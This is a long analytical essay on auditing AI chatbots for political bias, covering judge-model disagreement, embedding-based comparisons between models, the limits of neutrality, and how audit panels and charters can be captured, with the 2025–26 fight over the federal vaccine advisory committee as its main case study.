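Some of these differences come from new versions of the models. But the Post and the Swedish researchers both tested Grok 4.3, only weeks apart. In the Post's test, Grok presented only the left's side more often than only the right's, while in the Swedish test it was to the right of its rivals on several of the most heated issues. Both findings can be true, since the questions, language, length and scoring all differed.

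Audits of other kinds of bias have the same problem. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests of social bias, such as gender stereotyping, to ten leading models. The tests agreed that bias was present, but their rankings of the models were no better than random, possibly because the models were too similar to rank. If so, a buyer who chooses the model with the best score is relying mostly on random variation.

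### When the grader is a model

The choice of judge model can change a result even if the text being judged stays the same. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* had four judge models rate 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians, one from each encyclopedia. Claude rated 25 percent of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 86.9 percent neutral. Someone who wanted to present Grokipedia, which Grok writes, as neutral could use DeepSeek and report that 84 percent of its articles are neutral, while a critic could use Claude and report 15 percent.

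The comparison between the encyclopedias held up better. All four judges, including Grok, rated Wikipedia neutral more often, although the gap ranged from about 4 points with Grok to nearly 20 with Claude. Removing the definition of neutrality from the instructions left 86 percent of the ratings in a sample unchanged. But nobody has yet compared the ratings with those of human readers, so a mistake shared by all four judges could have gone unnoticed.

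*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mistake in how models classified news articles. The models often labeled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they recognized 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2 percent of far-right content. An audit that used such a model as its judge would often find left-wing bias in balanced text and miss most far-right material.

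Some audits depend less on the choice of judge. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests whether models favor particular countries in international conflicts, used a Claude judge and tested no Claude models. A second judge from another company produced rankings consistent with the first. The Post's reporter and an OpenAI judge model agreed on 98 percent of cases, probably because it's easier to say whether an answer contains an argument for each side than to rate how neutral it is.

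However, AI judges are a poor substitute for the public's impressions. Hall told Harrison that AI couldn't yet accurately predict how people would perceive an answer, so an auditor who claims to measure what voters would find fair still has to ask them.

### Comparing models with one another

An audit can avoid defining neutrality by testing only whether a model differs from its competitors. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose this method for finding rules that a company has quietly built into its model. The auditor puts the same questions to the suspect model and to a group of models from other companies. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. The suspect model's deviation score is the average distance between its answers and the other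 models' answers to the same questions. A statistical test then shows whether the suspect deviates more than the other models do.

As a second check, a judge model rates each answer for traits such as evasiveness and refusal, and the auditor subtracts the other models' median rating from the suspect model's. Arbabi and Kerschbaum applied the method to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, using 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. Their comparison group included a copy of DeepSeek-R1 hosted by Amazon, which helps separate what DeepSeek trained into the model from what DeepSeek adds on its own website.

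This works for complaints about hidden steering. If one chatbot avoids criticizing its owner and seven others don't, people can see that something is odd without a theory of fairness.

This method works much less well for measuring left-right lean. The embedding score shows that a model differs from the others but not in which direction, and it can't detect a lean that all the models share. If four models each lean 10 points left and a fifth is balanced, the balanced model will have the highest deviation score. This could easily happen, since all six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested leaned left under the usual prompt. The auditor also chooses the comparison group, and can make almost any model look ordinary by comparing it with similar ones.

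### Whether neutrality is possible at all

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* offers several arguments for its title. A moderate answer is a political position, since moderates are a political group. Saying nothing tends to favor whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden. Even if training introduced no slant, a model that is balanced on average could still be one-sided on a given day.

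These arguments are strongest against neutrality of effect, meaning that an answer leaves neither side better off. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished this from neutrality of procedure and neutrality of aim. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites Rawls for the claims that neutrality of effect is impossible and that nobody can satisfy all three at once. An auditor can accept all this and still use paired prompts to test whether a model treats two sides alike.

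*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* also accepts that neutrality comes in degrees, and sets out eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, avoid the question, present all reasonable views, or label its own bias. A whole system can treat every user alike, match each user's views, or disclose its overall lean. A market can offer many models with different leanings.

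These approximations conflict. The Princeton audit found that memory tilts ChatGPT's answers toward the user's own party. That is a fault if neutrality means treating every user alike, but a success if it means matching each user's views. In Convovo's forced choices, one model picks Democrats and the other picks Republicans. Each looks very bad when judged alone, but together they are a fair example of a diverse market.

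Somebody has to choose between these meanings, because calculation can't settle which one to use. A party that controls the choice can shift an audit's results considerably in its favor without falsifying anything.

### Facts on which the parties differ

Factual disputes are harder still. Balance suits questions of values, such as the death penalty, but *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* warns that balance may also require a model to include lower-quality information. The paper leaves open which viewpoints count as "reasonable".

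Public ratings don't solve this. Hall acknowledges that people may not see a correct answer as neutral, and suspects that a model with a just-the-facts tone could seem biased. He and his colleagues concentrated on questions where values matter most, which makes their results easier to interpret but leaves out the questions on which a biased model could do the most damage.

One of the Princeton questions was "How have the tariffs affected the country?" If the evidence showed that they had mostly raised prices, an accurate answer would hurt the party that imposed them, and a judge could rate it as favoring the Democrats. The rating would correctly describe whom the answer helps, but it wouldn't show that the model had done anything wrong.

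The Princeton design largely avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same question with memory on and off. The effect of the tariffs doesn't depend on who is asking, so if the answer is more favorable to the tariffs when the user is a Republican, the facts can't explain the difference. Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment has the same advantage. This is about as close to a neutral measure as an auditor can get, because it requires no list of settled facts and both parties should want their voters to get the same information. But it detects only bias that varies with the user, so a model that told everyone the same falsehood would pass.

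### What a captured auditor could exploit

Each of these choices has an innocent use but could also move the result toward the finding a party wants, so a captured auditor doesn't need to invent data.

| Choice | How an auditor could exploit it | What disclosure would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Topics and their weights | Favor issues on which the model leans the "right" way for the finding | The final list, which others can reweight, but not topics the auditor tried and dropped |
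| The supposed asker | Add or omit a sentence about the user's politics | Everything, if the auditor publishes the full prompts |
| Length and format | Allow 30 words, or demand one name | Everything, if the auditor publishes the full prompts |
| App or developer version, with or without search and memory | Test the setup that behaves worst | The setup, though outsiders may be unable to repeat the test |
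| Judge model | Use a strict judge for one company and a lenient one for another | The judge and the answers, which others can regrade, but not judges the auditor discarded |
| Refusals | Count them as bias, or drop them from the total | The effect on the result, if the auditor publishes the counts |
| Comparison group | Pick models that share the lean | The group, so that others can try a different one |
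| Combined scores | Merge bias with other faults | The separate figures, if the auditor publishes them |
| Settled facts | Put the other party's disputed claims on the list of errors | Where the auditor drew the line, but not whether it was right |
| Repeated runs | Rerun the test and report the most useful result | Nothing, unless the auditor registered the plan or logged every run |

Readers can easily overlook that a score combines bias with other failures. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which chatbots' answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". Nearly 36 percent of the answers contained a factual error. The 90 percent figure doesn't show how many answers were biased, but a politician could easily quote it as if it did.

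Because Convovo's study released every answer, including refusals, a reporter in Taiwan could work out what the headline percentages left out. Publication helps least against selective reruns and bias in the list of settled facts, which can be completely public and still be partisan. Fixing the audit plan in advance, as Brundage's group proposes for safety audits, deals with selective reruns if the auditor also keeps a log that someone else can inspect.

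## Whether whoever appoints the members decides the findings

Publishing a list of settled facts does little good if one side chose everyone who wrote it. Controlling appointments is the most direct way to capture a panel, and a recent fight over vaccine advice shows how much it can change. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the government's vaccine advisory committee and picked their replacements. Within six months the new members had changed the advice on three kinds of vaccine. A federal judge has since examined how Kennedy chose them, so the record is unusually detailed.

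### Seventeen dismissals and three votes

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) dates from 1964, and the CDC has long set the national vaccination schedules based on its advice. Private insurers must pay in full for vaccines that ACIP recommends, and nearly 600 state and territorial laws and regulations refer to its recommendations, according to a count that government lawyers cite in Woodward, Mimnaugh and Zorn (2026), *Defendants-Appellants’ Motion to Calendar Oral Argument at the Earliest Available Date*.

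Kennedy announced the dismissals on June 9, saying he wanted to restore public trust in vaccines. He named the first new members two days later and added more in September and January. He also removed medical societies' representatives from the working groups that study the evidence and draft recommendations, on the grounds that the societies were "special interest groups". Three of the new committee's votes ended up before Murphy, the judge:

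- In June 2025 it voted to end the use of thimerosal, a preservative, in flu vaccines.
- In September it voted to stop recommending the COVID vaccine routinely and leave the choice to patients and their doctors.
- In December it voted 8 to 3 to leave parents to decide on the hepatitis B vaccine, including the dose given at birth, for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus.

The CDC adopted all three.

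The COVID vote is the best evidence that the appointments changed the findings. In May 2025, before he dismissed any ACIP members, Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending the COVID vaccine for healthy children and pregnant women, without consulting the committee. The CDC only partly followed the order on children, moving the vaccine from routine use to individual decisions. In September the committee he had picked voted to keep that category for children and extend it to adults.

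That evidence is circumstantial and doesn't show that Kennedy told anyone how to vote. The old committee might have changed some of this advice too. The CDC had already put four other vaccines in the individual-decision category, though each time for particular age groups and after a formal review of the evidence. The new members didn't always agree, either. They passed the hepatitis B change 8 to 3, and it would have failed 6 to 5 if three of the supporters had been opponents.

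The largest change bypassed ACIP, even though Kennedy had by then replaced the committee's members. On January 5, 2026, the CDC's acting director relied on the heads of three other health agencies to cut the number of routinely recommended childhood vaccines from 17 to 11. Officials have less need to capture a panel they can ignore. They would also have less need to capture a bias audit if their agency could reject a vendor's model whatever the auditors found, so the rules for an audit should specify when officials may depart from its findings and require them to give reasons.

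### What the judge counted

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On March 16, 2026, Murphy ruled that they would probably succeed in showing that the new committee broke FACA's fair balance requirement. He started from ACIP's purpose, which is to advise on vaccine use. Its charter requires members who know about immunization, have used vaccines in practice, have done vaccine research, or can assess whether vaccines work and are safe.

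Murphy then compared the committee's 15 members with that list and found that at most six had meaningful experience with vaccines. Those six included two whom he assumed were qualified without examining them, because Kennedy had appointed them after the medical groups filed their motion. Among the other 13, he found no evidence of relevant expertise for six: a pharmacist, an obstetrician, a psychiatrist, a pediatric cardiologist, an emergency physician and a transplant surgeon. Three more had some relevant experience but not enough, including a professor of operations management who had published two papers on vaccines.

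Murphy accepted that many of the members were experts in their own fields. He also left room for the government to produce more evidence, since it had relied on the short biographies on ACIP's website.

The selection process also counted against the government. Choosing a member used to take about two years. Officials invited candidates from some 30 affiliated organizations and from universities, collected letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest forms, and had a steering committee review the applicants. Kennedy named his first replacements less than four months after taking office, so his search was much shorter. His department published no notice asking for nominations and ignored its own year-round application system. It gave no reason for abandoning the old process, and Murphy treated that omission as a separate legal fault.

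Murphy suspended the three votes because of who had cast them, and didn't decide whether they were right on the science. The medical groups had also argued that Kennedy exerted undue influence over the committee, but Murphy decided he didn't need to address that.

So the ruling is about competence and procedure much more than opinion. If Kennedy had spent two years on the search, followed every step, and chosen 13 experienced vaccine researchers who all happened to agree with him, the medical groups would have had a far weaker case, although the members' votes might have been the same. An official who wants a partisan audit of AI models could learn from this and appoint well-qualified partisans.

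President Biden appointed the judge, so people who distrust the ruling can ask whether that decided it, but the ruling doesn't look partisan. He refused the medical groups' request to ban further meetings, declined to suspend Kennedy's May 2025 order, and called irreparable harm a close question. In letting the groups sue, he relied partly on a 2022 decision in a case against Biden's education secretary. America First Legal, the conservative group that later sued the Stanford researchers, had brought that case, so opponents of either party can use the fair balance rule.

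### The government's defense

In the trial court, the government said the new committee was balanced, because its members all had advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. It also argued that if there was a problem, the judge should suspend only as many members as necessary to fix it.

On appeal the government dropped that defense without conceding the point and argued that courts can't review appointments like these. In Woodward and Zorn (2026), *Reply Brief for Federal Defendants-Appellants*, Justice Department lawyers deny that appointing members determines what a committee recommends. They point out that the members must then deliberate and reach a majority vote, and the CDC director must decide whether to adopt the result. They say any harm to doctors comes from the recommendations the CDC adopts, which doctors can challenge in court, and not from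 the choice of members. The medical groups reply that a remade committee would predictably change the advice.

The medical groups describe what happened more accurately. The committee made the changes, and the CDC adopted all three disputed votes. But Woodward and Zorn are right about the January cuts. If the director ignored the committee, its membership can't have caused them.

Their legal position would matter for bias audits. They accept that courts can enforce fair balance, but only when an agency issues a written rule about who may serve or makes a final decision that relies on an unbalanced panel. The Environmental Protection Agency issued such a rule in 2017, when it barred scientists who held its grants from serving on its panels.

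A federal panel of party loyalists could announce that a company's model leans 10 points left. Under the government's theory, the company couldn't challenge the panel's membership until an agency acted on the finding, say by terminating a contract. The agency might never need to act, because the published score could itself harm the company. Newspapers would report it, customers might leave, and the company might retrain its model to avoid a second bad result, all without any decision that a court could review.

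### A committee that cannot meet

Murphy suspended the appointments of the 13 members he had examined, along with their votes and the January cuts. This put the June 2024 childhood schedule back into effect while the case continues (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee*, 2026). But Murphy didn't reinstate the 17 people Kennedy had dismissed, which left ACIP with two members. It hasn't met since.

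The government appealed only the part about the members. A three-judge panel heard the case in Boston on October 6, 2026. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reported that some of the judges doubted the remedy. Chief Judge David Barron said the order didn't explain why the law allowed or justified blocking the appointees. He found it "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address". A lawyer for the medical groups answered that the order gave important protection to public health. The court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December.

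These doubts concern Murphy's remedy more than the problem he found. The appeals court could restore Kennedy's power to fill the committee without finding that his first appointees were balanced. The government has said that if it wins, it would appoint "a different ACIP, not the current ACIP", which suggests that the lawsuit has already changed its plans.

Each side blames the other for the standstill, and both accounts are believable. The order doesn't forbid new appointments, and the medical groups say Kennedy could choose qualified people. The government says the groups would challenge anyone he chose, and quotes their lawyer as saying in an interview that if more appointments came, "you can rest assured that we will act".

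In August the Food and Drug Administration approved a new flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over, but no working committee could recommend it, and insurers have to cover a vaccine without charge only if it is recommended. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) covers a conference where Rochelle Walensky, a Harvard professor of medicine, listed other gaps, including whether to vaccinate babies earlier during the current measles outbreak. Medical societies have issued their own advice, but a past president of the American College of Physicians called that "a Band-Aid". Kennedy's department narrowed the committee's role in a new charter in June and is taking nominations for members until December 31.

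A stalled panel helps those who don't want a bias audit. A company with a slanted model can keep selling it, and an official who would rather have no audit than an honest one can stop the audit by making appointments a court will block. The simplest protection is a holdover rule, under which existing members keep serving until lawfully chosen successors replace them. With that rule, ACIP's old members would have kept serving during the litigation.

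The courts are also slow. Nine months passed between the dismissals and the ruling, and almost nine more have passed without a final decision. An AI company may release several models in that time, so an audit needs protections that work before anyone sues.

### Building a panel that is harder to pack

Someone who both draws up the list of candidates and chooses from it can fill a panel with allies. The old process for ACIP, the federal vaccine advisory committee, separated these jobs by having a steering committee recommend names and the health secretary appoint members. But nothing stopped the secretary from skipping the recommendations until a court intervened.

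For a federal audit panel, Congress could name the nominating bodies in a statute and invalidate any appointment from outside their lists. A company could have its board choose auditors from lists supplied by outside groups, with no role for the executives responsible for the model. The company would have to put this in a contract that the nominating groups could enforce, because it could too easily drop a promise made in a blog post.

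The groups that nominate members can also be captured or distrusted. Kennedy dismissed medical societies as special interests, and many conservatives would say the same of an academic association that nominated bias auditors. Giving several groups with different politics a few seats each is better than relying on one respected body, because even though some groups will send loyalists, none could send a majority.

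Limiting how many seats one party may hold offers only partial protection, because whoever appoints the members can leave the other party's seats empty. The FTC has such a limit, yet only two commissioners voted on its AI policy statement. Requiring members from both parties to be present for a vote would fix this, but it would also let either party block an audit by not attending. A holdover rule, which keeps members in office until their successors are appointed, would at least prevent anyone from emptying seats by refusing to appoint replacements.

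Staggered terms, which end at different times, stop an official from replacing all the members at once. How much they help depends on their length. The table is for a panel of nine on which nobody resigns.

| Terms (invented panel of nine) | Seats a new president fills in two years | In four years | Majority possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal at will | 9 | 9 | At once |
| Three years, three seats a year | 6 | 9 | In the second year |
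| Six years, three seats every other year | 3 | 6 | By the fourth year |
| Nine years, one seat a year | 2 | 4 | In the fifth year |

Only the nine-year terms prevent a president from appointing a majority within one presidential term. But AI changes enough in nine years that some members' technical knowledge would become outdated, so an agency might prefer shorter terms for its technical staff and long terms for the people who decide what counts as balanced. Staggered terms also do little to protect a closely divided panel, where a single new appointment can change the majority.

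In a company, staggering members' terms only delays one person's control of the panel, because a founder or chief executive may stay for decades and eventually fill every seat. Outside groups should therefore keep their nominating role for as long as the panel exists. A company that hires an audit firm instead of a panel could sign a contract for several years and avoid replacing the firm just before a major release.

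Long terms do little to protect auditors' independence if whoever appoints them can remove them early, as is usually the case on federal advisory committees. An agency could promise not to dismiss its auditors without cause, but its next head could withdraw the promise. Congress could put this limit in a statute, though presidents have often objected to limits on their power to remove officials.

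It would be prudent to design a federal panel that still works if the president can dismiss its members. The statute could have the group that nominated a departing member nominate the replacement, so that dismissing an auditor wouldn't let the president pick the next one. It could also require the agency to publish its reasons for a dismissal, along with any unfinished findings. A president could still fire all nine members, but would gain much less by doing so.

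A company has more freedom here because it can bind itself by contract. It could pay the auditor for the whole term in advance and allow dismissal only for stated causes, such as misconduct, an undisclosed conflict of interest or failure to do the work. An outside arbitrator, not the company, should decide whether a cause applies. These limits will sometimes protect a mediocre auditor, but a company can tolerate that more easily than the public can tolerate an auditor who fears being fired for reporting a bad score.

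Murphy could count qualified members only because ACIP's charter listed the kinds of knowledge they needed. If it had asked only for "distinguished experts," he would have had little basis for counting. The charter of a bias audit should state the expertise each seat requires. It might reserve two seats for people who know how to test language models, two for statisticians, one for a survey researcher, and four for people who understand the main political sides well enough to recognize a fair statement of each.

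An agency would publish those descriptions when it asks for nominations, then explain how each appointee meets them. A company could do the same in its report on the audit. In both cases, outsiders could object before the panel votes, when it is still easy to replace someone who doesn't fit the description.

Descriptions of this kind work well for the technical seats, because it is easy to check whether someone has run a large survey. But whether someone can state the conservative case on abortion fairly is a matter of opinion, and liberals and conservatives may disagree. One partial test is to have each candidate write a short defense of a position they reject, then ask people who hold that position whether the defense is good.

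AI audits also have a protection that vaccine panels lack, because auditors can store a model's answers and score them again. The panel could have each new group of members grade the same set of old answers. If a new panel excludes left-only answers that the old one counted, and the reported lean flips from left to right, the change can't come from the model, because the answers are identical. The new members might still be right to exclude those answers, but they would have to defend the change in public, and everyone could see how much the appointments affected the result.

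## Whether a written charter restrains anyone

Kennedy promised senators at his confirmation hearing that he wouldn't alter the vaccine committee, according to *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research center at the University of Minnesota. Nobody could sue him for breaking that promise. The committee's charter was more useful because Kennedy had signed it and the medical groups could compare his appointees with it line by line.

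A charter restrains an official only by giving judges, staff and critics a written description of what the official was supposed to do. It no longer does so once the official can rewrite it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s health department rewrote the charter of its vaccine advisory committee, ACIP, twice in 2026.

### The charter as evidence

Murphy called the charter "instructive" for deciding what FACA's fair balance requirement meant for this committee, but he didn't treat it as a law that Kennedy had broken. FACA covers panels on every subject, so it doesn't specify how many vaccine researchers a vaccine committee needs. The charter provided a more specific standard, and the government would have struggled to call a standard it had written unreasonable.

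Murphy used ACIP's membership balance plan in the same way. A balance plan is an agency's written account of the expertise and views a panel needs and how the agency will find members. Under ACIP's plan, dated January 2024, a steering committee was to consider the mix of specialties, from pediatrics and nursing to consumer issues. The CDC had used the same wording in a public call for nominations as far back as 2008.

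The plan also helped turn a dispute about particular seats into the suspension of 13 people. Murphy refused the government's request for a narrower suspension, partly because officials had departed from the plan without explaining why, which suggested to him that the whole appointment process was tainted.

The missing explanation matters because courts generally let an agency change its policy if it admits the change and gives reasons. If Kennedy had first amended the charter and the plan, explained why in a few pages, and then appointed the same people, Murphy would have had much less to compare the appointees with. The fair balance requirement would still have applied, but he would have had to interpret it with little guidance.

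The old charter also had no clause on dismissals, so it gave the 17 fired members nothing to rely on. Its holdover clause let members serve for 180 days after their terms expired if no successor had taken office, but it didn't protect members the secretary fired mid-term. The charter named 30 outside organizations, including the American Academy of Pediatrics, as nonvoting liaisons but didn't mention the working groups, so Kennedy could remove the organizations from those groups without changing the charter.

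### How balance plans became optional

Until December 2025, federal regulations required an agency to have a balance plan whenever it established or renewed an advisory committee. The General Services Administration, which writes those regulations, dropped the requirement on December 16 in *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration’s Deregulatory Priorities* (2025). This final rule also covered government aircraft, mail and motor vehicles, and took effect on publication.

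GSA said it was removing provisions that no statute explicitly required. FACA requires balance but not a plan for achieving it, so removing balance plans fits that explanation, and nothing in the explanation suggests that vaccines were the reason. But in its summary of the changes, GSA promised to "increase accountability" for advisory committees and didn't mention balance plans. Most readers would have learned of the removal, if at all, from a footnote in Murphy's ruling.

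Existing plans didn't disappear, and Murphy noted that ACIP still had one. When agencies set up or renew a committee at their own discretion, they also have to explain in writing how they will select a balanced membership. The CDC's explanation, in the Federal Register (2026), lists relevant fields from immunology to health economics. Under it, the search for candidates "may include" a public call for nominations, outreach to professional associations, and recommendations from current or former members. Murphy had counted Kennedy's failure to publish a call for nominations against him, but an official could now skip it and still comply with this text.

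A federal panel set up today on AI bias would therefore have no balance plan unless its agency chose to write one. A company or political party that objected to the panel's members would have to rely mostly on the charter.

### The vaccine committee's three charters

ACIP's charter lasts two years, and officials routinely renewed it "with little fanfare", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Updated rules for CDC vaccine advisory panel reflect Kennedy skepticism* (2026). Murphy ruled on March 16, and Kennedy approved a heavily revised charter on March 31. A renewal was due in April 2026 anyway, so the timing doesn't show that Kennedy was responding to the ruling, but the extent of the revisions is more suspicious.

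The earlier version is CDC's *Amendment to the Charter of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, and the April version is CDC's *Charter, Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*. The June column is based on the passages that CIDRAP quotes and describes.

| Clause | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Members know immunization practice and public health, or have expertise in using, researching or assessing vaccines | Knowledge of any one of 12 fields is enough, including medicine, data science and "recovery from serious vaccine injuries" | Members "collectively represent a balanced range" of relevant expertise |
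| Meetings | About three a year | At the discretion of the designated federal officer, in consultation with the chair | Same as April |
| Liaison groups | 30 named, plus any the secretary thinks necessary | 33 named, with four added and the obstetricians' college dropped | Four little-known groups with a history of anti-vaccine statements join the advisers |
| Task | Advise on using vaccines to control disease | Also advise on gaps in vaccine safety research and review other countries' schedules | Also consider other ways to prevent disease |

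The April charter lasted only weeks. It took effect retroactively from April 1, as Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New ACIP Charter Signals Possible Change in Priorities for Committee* (2026) reports, but the CDC didn't publish notice of the renewal until April 6. Revised federal regulations required officials to wait seven days after publishing the notice before filing the charter, according to Word & Brown's *HHS Withdraws Amended Vaccine Advisory Panel Charter* (2026). In May the CDC withdrew the notice and acknowledged an "administrative error". The charter had lapsed, and the CDC had to re-establish the committee. The timing rule that the administration broke came from its own December revision, which also ended the balance-plan requirement.

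That was a restraint, though a weak one. The committee couldn't meet anyway because of Murphy's order, and by the end of June it had another new charter with an even looser expertise clause.

*Expertise.* Under the April wording, almost all of the nine members Murphy found lacking would qualify, though their knowledge of vaccines hasn't changed. Five are doctors in other specialties and would qualify under "medicine" alone. The professor of operations management would probably qualify under data science or statistical analysis, and the tuberculosis researcher under epidemiology. Only the pharmacist's case is arguable.

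The June wording goes further because no individual member can fail it; only the panel as a whole can lack "a balanced range" of expertise. That gives a judge very little to check, though there is a respectable case for it, since a good committee needs people who know different things and a consumer representative shouldn't have to be a vaccine researcher. Jake Scott, an infectious-disease doctor at Stanford, told CIDRAP that it was hard to read the change as anything other than "retrofitting the rules to fit the people who failed them." The department's spokeswoman said the charter clarified the committee's role and improved transparency, accountability and efficiency, but that doesn't explain why the expertise clause had to become vaguer.

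The old ACIP charter called for approximately three meetings a year, and a CDC employee decided when to call them, so the clause was never strict. Its removal still matters because an official who dislikes what the panel might say can now decline to convene it without violating the charter. In a July letter, nine pharmacy organizations asked Kennedy to restore a minimum number of meetings (AACP, *CDC ACIP Charter Changes*, 2026).

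The letter also gives an example of a loophole the charter already had. The charter required ACIP to consider any new use of a vaccine at its next regular meeting "as appropriate", a qualifier that lets a committee postpone almost anything. The Food and Drug Administration approved a label change for a meningococcal vaccine in May 2025, and ACIP had already reviewed the data, but the committee didn't consider a recommendation at its June meeting.

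Liaison groups don't vote, so four new ones among 33 can't directly change the result of a vote. But they affect what the members hear and make a one-sided panel look as though it has consulted widely. The April text dropped the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, although Kennedy's May 2025 order on COVID vaccines had concerned pregnant women.

The change to the committee's task is probably the most important one and the easiest to overlook. The April charter directed the committee to review other countries' vaccination schedules. Officials had used the same kind of comparison to justify the January cuts that Murphy suspended. The charter also called for attention to adverse effects, the cumulative effects of vaccines, and gaps in safety research. Scott described the June version as an instruction "to build the case against" vaccines. That would be too strong for the April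 text, which also called for strategies to promote "optimal vaccine coverage". Still, a panel that has to keep looking for gaps will keep reporting them, however honest its members are.

Audits of AI models have the same weakness. If a charter tells auditors to investigate whether chatbots suppress conservative views, honest auditors may find some suppression and report it accurately. But they won't report any liberal views that the same chatbots suppress, because the charter doesn't ask them to look for those.

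Medical groups objected to these changes. In a statement published by the American College of Physicians (2026), more than 130 organizations criticized the April version and argued that the charter "should not be an ideological document". Four infectious-disease societies warned in the Pediatric Infectious Diseases Society's *New ACIP Charter Will Delay Vaccine Access* (2026) that the June version would make the CDC director responsible for governing the committee and so "intensify politicization". They may be right, but the old charter had already let a CDC employee approve the agendas and adjourn the meetings. Because both texts were public, critics could make precise objections, but they couldn't force the department to accept them.

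### What Kennedy couldn't rewrite

The April charter dropped the recordkeeping section, which had opened the committee's records to the public. This probably made little legal difference, because FACA requires open records anyway. The promise to publish adopted recommendations in the CDC's weekly bulletin existed only in the charter, so the CDC could drop it, and under the April text they "may" appear there.

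Federal laws also protected ACIP's place in vaccine policy. Laws on private insurance, Medicaid, veterans' health care and free vaccines for children all refer to ACIP or its recommendations. Murphy reasoned that these references would be pointless if the CDC director could change the schedule without consulting the committee. He gave this as one ground for suspending the January cuts, and Kennedy couldn't get around that ruling by amending the committee's charter.

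But Congress gave the committee's advice weight without controlling who sits on the committee. ACIP exists under general legal authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP)*, and the health secretary approves its charter. CIDRAP's *State of U.S. Vaccine Policy* (2026) reports that the secretary also keeps the final say on membership under the new wording. This arrangement is attractive to anyone who wants to capture a panel, because insurers must act on adopted recommendations whoever the members are.

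Congress could make the same mistake with AI. Suppose a law barred agencies from buying any model that a federal audit panel had found biased, and gave a cabinet secretary control of the panel's charter. Agencies couldn't ignore the panel, but the secretary could rewrite the definition of bias whenever the findings were inconvenient.

Some charters are much more specific. Drug Topics (2026) describes another federal vaccine commission with nine voting members. Three are health professionals, at least two of whom must be pediatricians. Three are members of the public, at least two of whom must be legal representatives of someone who suffered a vaccine-related injury or death. The other three are attorneys. The commission has to meet four times a year.

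Anyone can check whether these rules were followed, for example by counting whether there are three attorneys, without a judge or an expert witness. The rules protect the mix of occupations better than the mix of opinions, because a secretary could pick three attorneys who all make their living suing vaccine manufacturers.

In April, a physician interviewed by ContagionLive (2026) asked Congress for a vaccine committee "protected by congressional statute". Such a statute would have prevented most of the 2026 rewriting if it had included the expertise clause. If it had only required "appropriate expertise", Kennedy would have been about as free as before.

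### Making an audit's charter harder to amend

AI companies and federal agencies mostly write the rules for their own bias audits and can change those rules at will. A company can revise its audit charter, and the next administration can withdraw M-26-04, OMB's memo on federal AI contracts.

Charter amendments do the most harm in the middle of an audit. Suppose the maker of the invented model, which leans 10 points left when every answer counts, sees the draft result, amends the charter to exclude ten left-only answers as settled fact, and publishes a lean of zero. The published report complies fully with the charter in force that day. A rule that the charter in force when an audit begins governs it until the auditor publishes would prevent this. The rule costs almost nothing and needs no outside body, but a company that can amend the charter can also amend the rule, unless someone else has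 a say in amendments.

There are several ways to give someone else a say or at least slow the company down.

| Method | What it makes harder | How a determined company or official gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Changing a rule quietly before an awkward audit | Announce the change early and wait |
| Outside consent | Changing a rule alone | Win over the outside groups |
| Contract | Abandoning a rule without paying for it | Get the other party to agree, or let the contract expire |
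| Statute | Changing a rule without new legislation | Exploit vague wording, or leave the seats empty |

Notice periods take little effort and catch careless officials, as the April charter showed. Seven days is enough to embarrass an agency that forgets to give notice, but too short for outsiders to organize. Ninety days would be much more useful for AI. Anthropic published reports on two models about three weeks apart in September 2026, so a company on that schedule would have to release several models under the old rule before the new one applied. That would make it harder to time an amendment to rescue one bad score.

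Requiring outside consent for amendments is a stronger restraint, but its effect depends heavily on the voting rule. If five groups with different politics vote on amendments and three votes are enough, a party with three friendly groups can rewrite the charter. Requiring four votes means that party needs one more group, but it also lets any two groups block every change. Two groups that like a judge model's results could then stop an auditor from replacing it, even after the auditor finds that it systematically misreads sarcasm.

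For that reason, it makes sense to protect only part of the charter this way. Changing who appoints members, what the audit covers, or the duty to publish could require the groups' consent. Auditors could update the technical methods on their own after giving notice, if they rescored a stored set of answers under both the old and new methods and published the difference. The definition of settled fact should also be protected, even though it looks technical.

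A contract suits companies best. An AI developer could promise an audit firm, in an enforceable agreement, to keep the charter unchanged for three years. But the two parties can usually agree to change the contract, and an audit firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to agree. Letting the groups that nominate auditors enforce both the charter and their own role in appointments would fix much of this. Contracts could also help in government. If an agency writes its test rules into a vendor's contract, those rules stay in force when OMB withdraws a memo, although the agency can still renegotiate them or let the contract expire.

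A statute is the only method on the list that reliably survives a change of administration, but it is also the slowest to correct. Congress should probably use it to set requirements that won't become outdated, such as seat descriptions, a minimum number of meetings, publication of results and equal treatment of both sides' answers. If Congress had written a particular questionnaire or judge model into law in 2024, auditors would still be using it.

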